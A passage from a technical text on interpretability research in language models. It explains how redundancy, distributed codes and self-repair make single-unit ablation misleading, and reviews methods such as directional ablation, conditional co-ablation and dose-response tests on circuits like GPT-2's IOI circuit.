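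Measuring the logits of vowel-initial and other words after each ablation would help distinguish this explanation from one in which a later layer saturates once a few of the neurons are active. Under either explanation, the behaviour persists when any one of the six neurons is ablated.

Shilov and colleagues ablated almost all the other MLP neurons in the six layers before they removed any of the six neurons. When they found that five were enough, only the few always-on neurons in those layers could have been making up for the missing one, apart from the five themselves. This is strong evidence that the redundancy is within the group. Ordinary single-unit ablation differs because it leaves the rest of the network intact. The other neurons might then help replace a lost member or might oppose the ones that remain, and these 64 runs can't show which.

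The choice of prompts also fixes part of the result. All 100 prompts had already passed the tests, so the divergence was bound to be low with the whole group present and high with every member ablated. The selection did not determine the effect of ablating only some members, including the finding that ablating any one alone was harmless.

Other groups are less tolerant of ablation. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps copy a name from earlier in the text. In one prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the intact model repeats "Delta" with near certainty, but without the group it predicts "location". When Shilov and colleagues repeated the subset experiment on this group, ablating a single neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating the neurons one at a time would therefore identify it.

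Despite that figure, the layer-23 neuron may be unable to copy names alone. The other six may contribute nothing without it, or it may contribute nothing without them. A researcher could distinguish these cases by comparing the effect of keeping only the layer-23 neuron with that of keeping the whole group. The method also found the "an" group and the copying group in the same way, so a researcher cannot tell whether neurons are redundant just because they are important on the same prompts.

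### How much of the model such groups explain

At one level of granularity, the search produced 5,281 groups that passed the tests on at least ten prompts each. Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort these groups by function and found that 42.3% completed common phrases, such as "each other". Only 2.9% dealt with grammar, but they accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be wrong or too broad, but the coverage figures do not depend on them.

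For 10.3% of the held-out prompts, a group of neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% when a single group had to account for at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. With groups limited to 16 neurons, 6.7% of prompts still had at least one layer explained.

With so many groups and prompts, some groups will pass by luck. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the size of each group and the number of groups each neuron belonged to. In a smaller run, with groups built from one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered 2.91% of prompts and the real ones covered 9.94%. The real groupings clearly matter, but the shuffled groups still achieve almost a third of their coverage.

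Calling these prompts "explained" also overstates the result, because the group only has to account for what the MLP neurons in certain layers contribute at the last token. A group may work together with attention heads or earlier-token neurons that the method never examined. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons may register the numbers where they appear and others may add them at the equals sign.

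The remaining 90% of prompts do not necessarily involve distributed codes. Shilov and colleagues point out that the search may miss a small group because too few prompts depend on it, because the scores fail to identify its members, or because the algorithm splits it up. At each level of granularity, the algorithm assigns each neuron to only one group, although a neuron may belong to several mechanisms. Shilov and colleagues therefore do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour small groups could explain.

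They suggest that a network may devote a few neurons to computations it needs often and must get exactly right, such as closing a bracket or choosing a singular verb. This would fit the simple, concentrated cases in image classifiers and in judgements of truth. They did not test the idea, and their method also finds frequent computations most easily.

### Ablating a direction

Finding the right set of units isn't enough when the quantity is in a distributed code, because those units usually carry other quantities as well. Two units are enough to see the problem. Let their activations be

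$$u_1 = P + Q, \qquad u_2 = P - Q$$

A later layer recovers $P$ as half the sum of the two activations and $Q$ as half their difference. On a prompt where $P$ is 6 and $Q$ is 2, the activations are 8 and 4.

| Intervention | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Recovered $P$ | Recovered $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Ablate the first unit | 0 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Ablate the second unit | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
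| Ablate both units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the direction of $P$ | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Ablating either unit alone distorts $Q$ without removing $P$. Ablating both units removes $P$ completely but also removes $Q$. If the network needs $Q$ for a second behaviour, that behaviour fails too, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it depends on $P$.

The intervention in the last row removes $P$ and leaves $Q$ unchanged. The two activations can be plotted as a point in a plane, with one axis for each unit. Increasing $P$ moves the point along the diagonal on which both activations rise equally, and increasing $Q$ moves it at right angles to that diagonal. The intervention therefore removes the point's position along the diagonal and keeps its position at right angles to it.

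For any number of units, let $h$ be the vector of their activations and $\hat v$ a vector of length 1 that points in the direction to be removed. Ablating the direction replaces $h$ with

$$h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

The dot product $h \cdot \hat v$ is how far $h$ extends along $\hat v$, and the formula subtracts that component from $h$. In the example, $\hat v$ is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, so the formula subtracts $(6,6)$ from $(8,4)$. Setting a single unit to zero is the special case in which $\hat v$ lies along that unit's axis. The same formula works on the residual stream, where it removes a pattern regardless of how many heads and neurons contributed to it.

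The separation is perfect here only because the two directions are at right angles. If another quantity used the first unit alone, removing the direction of $P$ would remove half of that quantity from the first unit and add a spurious trace of it to the second. Many researchers believe that networks store more quantities than they have units by using directions that are only roughly at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. Removing one direction would then disturb others slightly, though usually much less than ablating every unit involved.

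*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* compared single-unit and joint ablation in a small language model. One unit in the model's first layer distinguished very common tokens, such as commas and "the", from content words such as "Nintendo". Ablating that unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the direction in the layer's output that carried the same distinction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For another unit, which marked sentence boundaries, the corresponding ratio was 228. The paper concludes that researchers who ablate only units in a redundant network will systematically underestimate how much a feature matters.

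A random direction is a weak control for these ratios. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a typical vector has almost no component along any one random direction, so removing that direction changes the vector very little. The control shows only that not every direction matters. To show that the direction under study is special, and doesn't just carry a large share of the activation, a researcher would have to remove other directions that carry as much.

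In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used the same operation on a large, ordinary model, Llama-3.3-70B. He gave the model 100 requests for something mildly at odds with commonly trained values, such as a message with an unkind premise. It asked for clarification instead of answering 42 of them. To find a direction for this behaviour, he took the average residual stream at layer 40 of 80 just before the model began a response that asked for clarification, and subtracted the average for the other responses.

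He fitted the direction on half of the requests and removed it while the model answered the other half, then swapped the halves. He removed it at every layer because later layers could otherwise restore it. A panel of language models classified the responses.

| Requests tested | No ablation | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
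| Second half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The table shows the number of requests on which the model asked for clarification. In the second test, 18 responses switched away from clarification and none switched towards it. The two fitted directions were largely the same although they came from different requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). Adding the direction instead of removing it raised the clarification rate from 40% to 86% at the strongest setting, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%.

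This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the direction, but the model still made some clarification requests, so the direction isn't the whole mechanism. The fitted direction may also represent how vague the prompt is, as well as a tendency to seek clarification. A much smaller model that had never produced these responses could partly predict them from the prompts, probably because vague requests invite questions.

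The experiment also doesn't show that ablating units would have failed. Jalal-Kamali did not ablate heads or neurons, and a few of them might write most of this direction. Removing a direction identifies a pattern that the behaviour depends on, but not the units that produce and use it.

### Few patterns in early layers and many in later ones

A different experiment can estimate how many separate patterns a block of units produces. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) ran it on a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters. He calls the model "legible" because he designed its units to be easier for people to read. Many of its MLP units, which he calls intersection units, multiply two numbers between 0 and 1, so each is strongly active only when both of the features it detects are present.

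Zeroing a typical intersection unit barely changed the loss, but zeroing all of them throughout the model raised it by 0.65 nats. Oskin points out that this contrast fits both redundancy and a distributed code. He then recorded everything that one layer's intersection units added to the residual stream, ablated those units, and put back a simplified version of their output built from only $r$ directions, where $r$ is the *rank* of the reconstruction. If hundreds of units all rise and fall together, one direction is enough to describe their combined output, but if they follow many different patterns, a good reconstruction needs many directions.

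In the first layer, a rank-4 reconstruction reversed 95% of the damage from the ablation. Oskin estimates that about 180 units shared each of a handful of patterns, and for each pattern he found one unit whose activation correlated with it at above 0.9. In the tenth and eleventh layers, a comparable reconstruction needed a rank of about 256 in a 768-dimensional residual stream. Each pattern there combined 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit correlated with it at only 0.4 to 0.7. One of the clearest patterns involved 21 units and marked clause and sentence boundaries.

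Oskin describes the early layers as redundant and the later ones as distributed, but the second description has better support. Rank counts the patterns in the block's output, and both networks at the start of this section have a rank of 1 because their units all follow one quantity. A low rank is therefore consistent with either a copied quantity or one spread evenly over many units. A first-layer unit with a correlation of 0.9 follows the right pattern, but it may supply only a small fraction of the strength that later layers need. To establish redundancy in the stricter sense, a researcher would have to keep only one unit per pattern and check that the loss stays low.

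A high rank alone is not conclusive either, because 256 units that each carried a separate quantity would also produce it. The low correlations with single units suggest a distributed code in the later layers.

Even there, some features are more distributed than others. In the eleventh layer, a single intersection unit detected line breaks perfectly, and single units detected digits, punctuation and capital letters almost as well as, or better than, the best combination of all the units. The patterns that no single unit matched tended to be more abstract and did not correspond to any particular word. Small groups of units for simple, word-like features can therefore exist in the same layer as distributed codes, which may be why Shilov and colleagues could find groups in the later layers of Llama.

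In the same experiment, a single direction in each layer accounted for 74% to 90% of the variation in the block's activity. But in the eleventh layer, putting back only that direction restored just 3.7% of the lost performance. Most of the useful computation was in many weaker patterns, so choosing only the most active direction would have missed it.

Oskin also tested whether training could change this arrangement. In his standard model, changing one concept meant editing a median of 562 units that were active together, and stronger edits increasingly affected predictions where the concept was absent. He then trained another version with a penalty on correlations between units. In that version, editing a single unit was enough, and the side effects fell by a factor of roughly 100, while performance on ordinary language tests stayed about the same. Oskin edited the units rather than ablating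 them, but ablating all 562 would probably have similar side effects, because many later units used their outputs. The comparison suggests that two models can perform equally well even if one copies a concept across many units and the other keeps it in one.

It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary language models. Oskin considers it plausible that conventional transformers have a similar structure, but he didn't run the rank experiment on one, although it would be possible to do so. His models were small, he trained each version only once, and the penalties that made their units easier to interpret also affected how the models distributed computation across those units.

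One direct comparison suggests that at least the numbers will not carry over to conventional models. Oskin estimated how many heads and MLP units contributed appreciably to predicting "than" after "The cat is much bigger". There were about 31 in the standard legible model and 15 in the version with the correlation penalty, but about 1,200 in a conventional model of the same size. The comparison covers a single prediction and counts contributions without ablating anything. If it is typical, behaviours in conventional models are spread over far more units than in Oskin's, and ablating any one unit would reveal even less.

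## Self-repair after ablation

The OR network's output survives the loss of $A_1$ because $A_2$ already produced enough by itself. In a trained transformer, ablating a head can also change what later heads and neurons produce, and these changes may make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*.

Redundancy and self-repair both make a single-unit ablation look harmless. A researcher can tell them apart by ablating the unit while holding later units at their outputs from the intact run, the same check used for preemption. The behaviour then survives if the units were redundant, but fails if it depended on later units changing their outputs.

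### Measuring self-repair

A head can raise the logit of the right word in two ways. It adds a pattern to the residual stream that favours the word, which is its *direct effect*, and it passes information to later units that may favour the word in turn. If nothing after the head reacted to an ablation, the logit would fall by exactly the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore measure self-repair as

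$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect lost} - \text{fall in the logit}$$

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. Other results are possible for the same head:

| Fall in the logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full compensation |
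| −0.1 (a rise) | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | Later units work less well without the head |

The figure is a net value, so if an ablation harms some later units and others compensate, the two changes cancel. The measure also suits heads that write the answer, such as name movers, better than heads that only supply information to other heads, because ablating the latter removes little direct effect.

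### From one circuit to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in the IOI circuit in 2022. When they ablated the three name movers together, GPT-2 small still usually favoured the right name. With the name movers ablated, they found eight heads whose direct effect on the logit difference was above a 2% threshold, and called them backup name movers.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the model's top prediction with the damage from ablating it. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggested, although it should do at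 least as much because it also deprives later layers of information.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the top prediction, lowered it less after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, which disables random units during training, so networks can develop self-repair without it.

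McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained part of the effect in GPT-2 small. They studied negative name mover 10.7, which lowers the score of a word that earlier layers are predicting if the word also occurs in the prompt. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so 10.7 lowers the score of "Mary" less, which offsets some of the loss without another unit taking over the name movers' work. This mechanism accounted for 39% of the self-repair in their test, which covered one narrow task.

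All this evidence came from narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models, replacing each head's output with its output on an unrelated passage. In Pythia-1B, for example, they used a million tokens of the model's training data. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The self-repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still did some damage. It also varied widely from one token to the next, even for a single head, and sometimes exceeded the original direct effect. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

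Part of it doesn't involve other heads or neurons at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the length of the vector, a step called normalisation. A head with a large direct effect usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it shortens the vector. The network then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, $L$ is the original logit and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then in a last-layer head with nothing but normalisation after it,

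$$\Delta L = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) L + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the rescaling reduces the loss from 0.5 to about 0.2. It matters much less when the researcher measures a difference between two logits. If "Mary" leads "John" by 3, the rescaling adds back only 0.06, so the loss is 0.45.

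Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation explains perhaps 30% of self-repair. Its share also depends on the value that replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of the relevant tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Under zero ablation, the resulting amplification can be strong enough to raise the logit of the right word even though the ablated head was supporting it.

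They trace another part of the self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons that cancel some of the output of earlier heads, and cancel less of it when one of those heads is ablated. This resembles copy suppression, but the neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt.

### Ranking units by how much their effect grows

To find the units that compensate for a loss, a researcher has to measure them after the loss has occurred. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July 2026, gives a procedure for this. The researcher starts with a known set of units, such as the three name movers, and then takes these steps:

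1. Run the intact model and record the logits of every word in the vocabulary.
2. Ablate each other unit alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole known set and record the new logits.
4. Keep the known set ablated, ablate each other unit in addition, and record how the logits change from step 3.
5. For each unit, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the units by the result.

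A unit scores high if it matters only after the known set is ablated, and zero if it matters equally whether the set is intact or ablated, however important it is. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so the procedure takes 283 ablated runs per prompt.

The "size" of a change is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each word weighted by its probability in the intact model. For example, if the model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10% and an ablation lowers only the first word's logit by 1, the size is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1² = 0.09. Lowering both logits by 1 gives a size of zero because the probabilities stay the same. The measure doesn't require a right answer, so the procedure needs only prompts.

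The proof that measurements of single units in the intact model can miss a backup uses a very simple network. Let $q$ be 1 when the known set is intact and 0 when it is ablated, and let $a_b$ be the activation of a backup, which is normally 1. The support for the answer is

$$q + (1-q)\,a_b$$

An irrelevant unit also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula. In the intact model, $q$ is 1 and the second term is zero, so changing or ablating the backup has no effect. The backup and the irrelevant unit therefore have the same activation, and both have a derivative and an ablation effect of zero. After the known set is ablated, $q$ is 0 and the backup supplies all the support for the answer, while the irrelevant unit still has no effect.

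The formula also shows that a researcher can tell the backup from the irrelevant unit by weakening the known set only slightly. If $q$ is 0.99, ablating the backup causes a drop of 0.01, while ablating the irrelevant unit has no effect.

### The backup heads in the IOI circuit

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested the procedure on the IOI circuit, replacing head outputs with zeros. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

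| Heads ablated | Sum of the separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects roughly add up, and nearly all the interaction is between the two groups. Ablating the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 when the name movers are intact and by 1.02 when they are already ablated. So a researcher who ablated only one group would badly underestimate both. Even with all eleven heads ablated, about half of the logit difference remains, so other heads also support the right name.

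The direct effects show where the compensation comes from:

| Source | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct effect was 2.52 logits, but removing it caused a net loss of only 0.28, so self-repair made up for 2.24, or 89%. The backups supplied only about half of this. The rest came mainly from the other 133 heads, including the two negative name movers, whose combined effect shifted from against the right name to slightly in its favour.

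The researchers tested the ranking by checking how high it placed the eight known backups. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Ranking by | State of the name movers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate of that effect | Intact | 0.665 |
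| Ablation effect | Ablated | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Applying the same subtraction to the gradient-based estimate raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.938. A high AUC still allows errors near the top of the list. Only four of the eight backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top twenty.

The test may be circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating the name movers. The researchers therefore used the intact model alone to build a second list of heads that attend to "Mary" and copy names but contribute little. Three of the five heads on this list were also on the original one. Ranking heads by growth reached an AUC of 0.983 on the second list, compared with 0.444 for ranking by single-unit effect.

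These backups are easier to find without ablation than the one in the proof. The researchers also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, which gave an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation. The proof doesn't exclude this, because it covers only measurements of one unit at a time and the correlation compares two. But part of this score comes from the correlation favouring late heads, since all the known backups are in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers alone, the AUC fell to 0.776 for the correlation but only to 0.909 for growth.

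### Controls for conditional co-ablation

The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any equally severe ablation. The researchers tested this by drawing 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. Ranking heads by their growth after ablating these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40 for identifying the backups, which is below chance.

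The choice of known set also affects the AUC. One name mover alone gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74. The procedure does not help find the known set, which has to come from earlier work.

Normalisation could also have caused the signal. When the researchers held the normalisation divisors at their pre-ablation values, the known backups retained 81% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983.

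As a further control, to test whether self-repair depends on the selected heads, the researchers ablated the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact run so they could not react. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the top eight heads by growth lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

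This shows that the top eight heads' reactions matter, but not that those heads are backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by the gradient-based estimate did even more damage (1.36), although none of them was a known backup, possibly because a frozen suppressor, such as 10.7, keeps lowering the score of "Mary" as strongly as before.

The researchers also used the ranking to improve an incomplete circuit. They ablated the name movers in a circuit without the backups and in the full model, then compared how much the logit difference fell. The two falls differed by 0.47. Adding the top eight heads by growth reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Choosing heads only by their effect in the ablated state reduced the gap further, to 0.18. Only one of those heads was a known backup, so a small gap doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones.

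### Weaker results beyond the IOI backups

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so the researchers used freezing to estimate how much each head compensated for a loss. They ablated four kinds of heads (name movers, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token), each on three forms of prompt. The rank correlation between growth and compensation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. It was about 0.20 for name movers and induction heads, and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. Growth therefore gives some information about which heads compensate, but in most cases it predicts their order poorly.

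A second test used eight models from other families and the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. The researchers ablated each model's four main induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by a ranking method, and compared the damage with that from ten random heads. Ranking by growth caused more damage than random choice in all eight models. But ranking by ordinary single-unit ablation caused more damage than growth in three of them, including GPT-Neo-1.3B, where it caused 8.8 times the damage of random heads, compared with 4.6 times for growth. Averaged over model families, growth scored 6.7 and the best gradient-based estimate scored 6.9.

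The test is also a weak check on a method designed to find backups, because any kind of damage raises the score. A head that is necessary for the task in every state would score well even if it never compensated for anything.

### Recruited or released?

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that some later units always oppose the signal from an earlier one, in proportion to its strength. Ablation weakens the signal, so these units oppose it less. A researcher who compares the model before and after ablation sees what looks like compensation, but on their account nothing is recruited during self-repair.

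They tested this on their true/false task, where one or two core neurons carry about half of the verdict. They varied the strength of the core's signal, instead of only deleting it, on a scale they call the *dose*, $\lambda$. At a dose of +1, the core keeps its activation on the current statement. At −1, it takes its activation on the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between them and favours neither verdict.

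At each dose, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict. To do so, they replaced the unit's activation with its value on the opposite statement at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. They report that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = o_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $o_r$ is the unit's contribution when the core favours neither verdict, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope is called a *counterweight*, and one with a positive slope is called a *relay*.

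One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B. On true statements, its fitted contribution to the margin for the correct verdict is −0.33 − 0.73$\lambda$ logits, where $\lambda$ is the core's dose. The neuron therefore lowers the margin by 1.06 logits in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$) and by 0.33 logits when the dose is 0, so removing the core's signal weakens this effect by 0.73 logits.

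Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later units across four models. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were fixed patterns in the output of a head or layer. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They then ran the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and ten heads in the two later layers as the later units. Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89.

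The trained weights support the idea that the coupling exists before any ablation. Units tended to have steeper slopes when the pattern they read more closely matched the pattern the core writes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the match doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it correlates about as strongly with the unit's effect in the intact model as with the slope.

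The dose scale may also explain why self-repair looks noisy. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 7 on one statement and 4 on its opposite. The midpoint is 5.5, and each activation is 1.5 away from it. Replacing the 7 with zero puts the neuron 5.5 below the midpoint, a dose of −5.5/1.5, or about −3.7. This reverses the signal and makes it much stronger, rather than removing it. Zeroing the same neuron on the opposite statement gives a dose of +3.7, which strengthens the original signal. Mean ablation with an average of 5 gives doses of about −0.3 on the first statement and +0.3 on the second. An ordinary ablation therefore applies a dose that the researcher didn't choose and that varies from prompt to prompt.

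### Limits of the dose law

The 68 of 81 slopes that differ from zero are weaker evidence for the law than they seem, because a curved response can also have a nonzero slope. To test for straightness, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the responses at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But interpolating between neighbouring measurements, which doesn't assume the law, left only about a quarter of the lines' squared error. So the responses are smooth and nearly straight, with some curvature. Beyond a dose of −1 they level off, and the law no longer holds.

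They also chose the units for output patterns that favour or disfavour words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units. In GPT-2 small, the count of seven depends on the analysis. If the intact run is left out, two of the reachable heads fail the test and one head that the swap cannot affect passes. If a different reference value is used, all ten pass.

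The method also requires a matched opposite for every prompt, which ordinary text doesn't have, so it can't yet show that the variation Rushing and Nanda found comes from uncontrolled doses. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, compared with perhaps 30% in the earlier work. Part of that gap may come from the measure, since rescaling affects the logit of one word much more than a difference between logits. Swapping the core's activation for its opposite may also reduce the norm of the residual stream less than ablating a head does.

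The evidence for a gradual response is good, and some of it comes from the other side of the dispute. *Conditional Co-Ablation* weakened the name movers in steps and measured the average cost of ablating a known backup at each step:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Average cost of ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

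The cost rises almost in a straight line, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on.

But a straight line doesn't show that a unit was opposing the answer. In the network from the proof, ablating the backup causes a drop of $1-q$, which is also a straight line that rises as the signal falls, so the backup counts as a counterweight. Yet it opposes nothing in the intact model, and it fully replaces the lost signal. A researcher has to look at a unit's contribution in the intact model, rather than its slope, to tell whether it is a backup or opposes the answer.

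By that test, the IOI circuit contains both. The eight known backups together support the right name in the intact model, and support it more strongly after the name movers are ablated. Head 10.7 normally opposes the right name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 once the name movers are ablated. So "released" describes 10.7 and the neuron in Gemma well, while "recruited" fairly describes some backups, provided it doesn't imply a switch.

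Conditional co-ablation ranks units by how much the size of their effect grows after the ablation. A released opponent's effect usually shrinks, so it tends to rank low even if it accounts for much of the self-repair. To find all the compensation, a researcher must also look for units whose effect has shrunk or changed sign.

### Backups that hardly respond

Some of the eight known backup heads may not be backups. Wang and colleagues found that only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how ablating each head affects the logit difference, first with the name movers intact and then with them ablated. For three of those four heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the effect changed by no more than 0.02. The table lists their results beside the slopes from the dose experiment. A positive change and a negative slope both mean that the head helps more when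 the name movers contribute less.

| Head | Change in ablation effect once the name movers are ablated | Slope in the dose experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | +0.10 | −0.012 (not reliable) |
| 11.9 | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | At most 0.02 either way | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | At most 0.02 either way | −0.004 (not reliable) |
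| 9.0 | At most 0.02 either way | Not tested |

These heads might have failed to respond because Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its value on one corrupted prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues used an average over many. But layer order is enough to explain why 9.0 didn't respond. It is in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and in an earlier layer than 10.0, so it never receives their output, and ablating them cannot change its own output, whatever the replacement value. The same is true of backup 9.7.

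For heads 10.1 and 10.10, the two experiments in the table used different interventions and both found little or no response. Both used activations from real prompts, so neither rules out a larger response to average activations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared zeros, averages, resampled values and random noise, and ranked the known backups almost equally well with all four. That suggests the replacement value makes little difference, but the paper's score covers the whole vocabulary, and less than 1% of each backup's effect on that score lies along the difference between the two names. A head could therefore rank high and still hardly affect the choice between "Mary" and "John".

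A more likely explanation is how Wang and colleagues selected the heads. They applied a threshold to each head's direct effect after ablating the name movers, not to the increase in that effect, so a head that copies "Mary" equally strongly before and after the ablation could pass. Such a head would be redundant with the name movers from the start, like $A_2$ in the OR network, and would not be part of self-repair. To settle this, a researcher could measure each head's direct and total effects before and after ablating the name movers, once with averages and once with corrupted prompts.

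## Choosing which units to ablate together

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all. A researcher could ablate every pair, and perhaps every triple, but not every larger group. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, has 1,024 heads and therefore 523,776 pairs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each neuron at each token as a separate unit. A 70-billion-parameter model then has 2.7 billion units on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, too many to ablate even one at a time.

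Ablating every pair would also miss some mechanisms, because a network with three redundant units can lose any two without effect. Researchers therefore need a way to find sets worth testing. Sometimes earlier results suggest which units to group. Conditional co-ablation starts from a set known to matter, and Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons that mattered on the same prompts. Otherwise, researchers can rank units by their individual effects, divide joint effects among them, fit unit scores to the results of random ablations, or train a switch for every unit.

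### Ranking units by separate scores

The simplest method is to score every unit separately, sort the scores and ablate the top $k$ units together. Scoring $N$ units by ablation takes $N$ ablated runs per prompt. A gradient makes this much cheaper. If a unit's activation is $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one, and $Y$ is the chosen measure, then the effect of replacing $a$ with $a'$ is roughly

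$$\hat E = (a - a')\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

This estimate, called attribution patching, covers every unit in the model using two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives. Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter and then patch the highest-scoring units individually. The second step catches units whose scores are too high, but it misses units whose scores are wrongly low because those units are not patched.

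Redundancy produces such scores. In the OR network, changing one head doesn't affect the output while the other is working, so each head has a gradient and an ablation effect of zero. No choice of $k$ below the total number of units guarantees that both heads will be included.

One improvement is to choose units in steps: ablate each unit alone, keep the most damaging ablation in place, and test the remaining units again. Choosing $k$ units takes about $N \times k$ ablated runs. Later steps can reveal a unit whose substitute has already been ablated, but the search still has to choose the first member of a redundant pair while the other can compensate for its loss. In the three-unit example, the search chooses C first and A or B second, so it doesn't ablate the strongly interacting pair, A and B, together until the third step.

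Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradient scores with ablation in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each had four layers with four heads and one MLP per layer, making 20 components. Ye trained them on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer ones. The gradient score was the size of the loss's gradient with respect to a component's weights. This measure is common in pruning and differs from attribution patching. The gradient and ablation rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversal. For sorting, the average was 0.27, and one of the ten networks had a correlation of −0.18.

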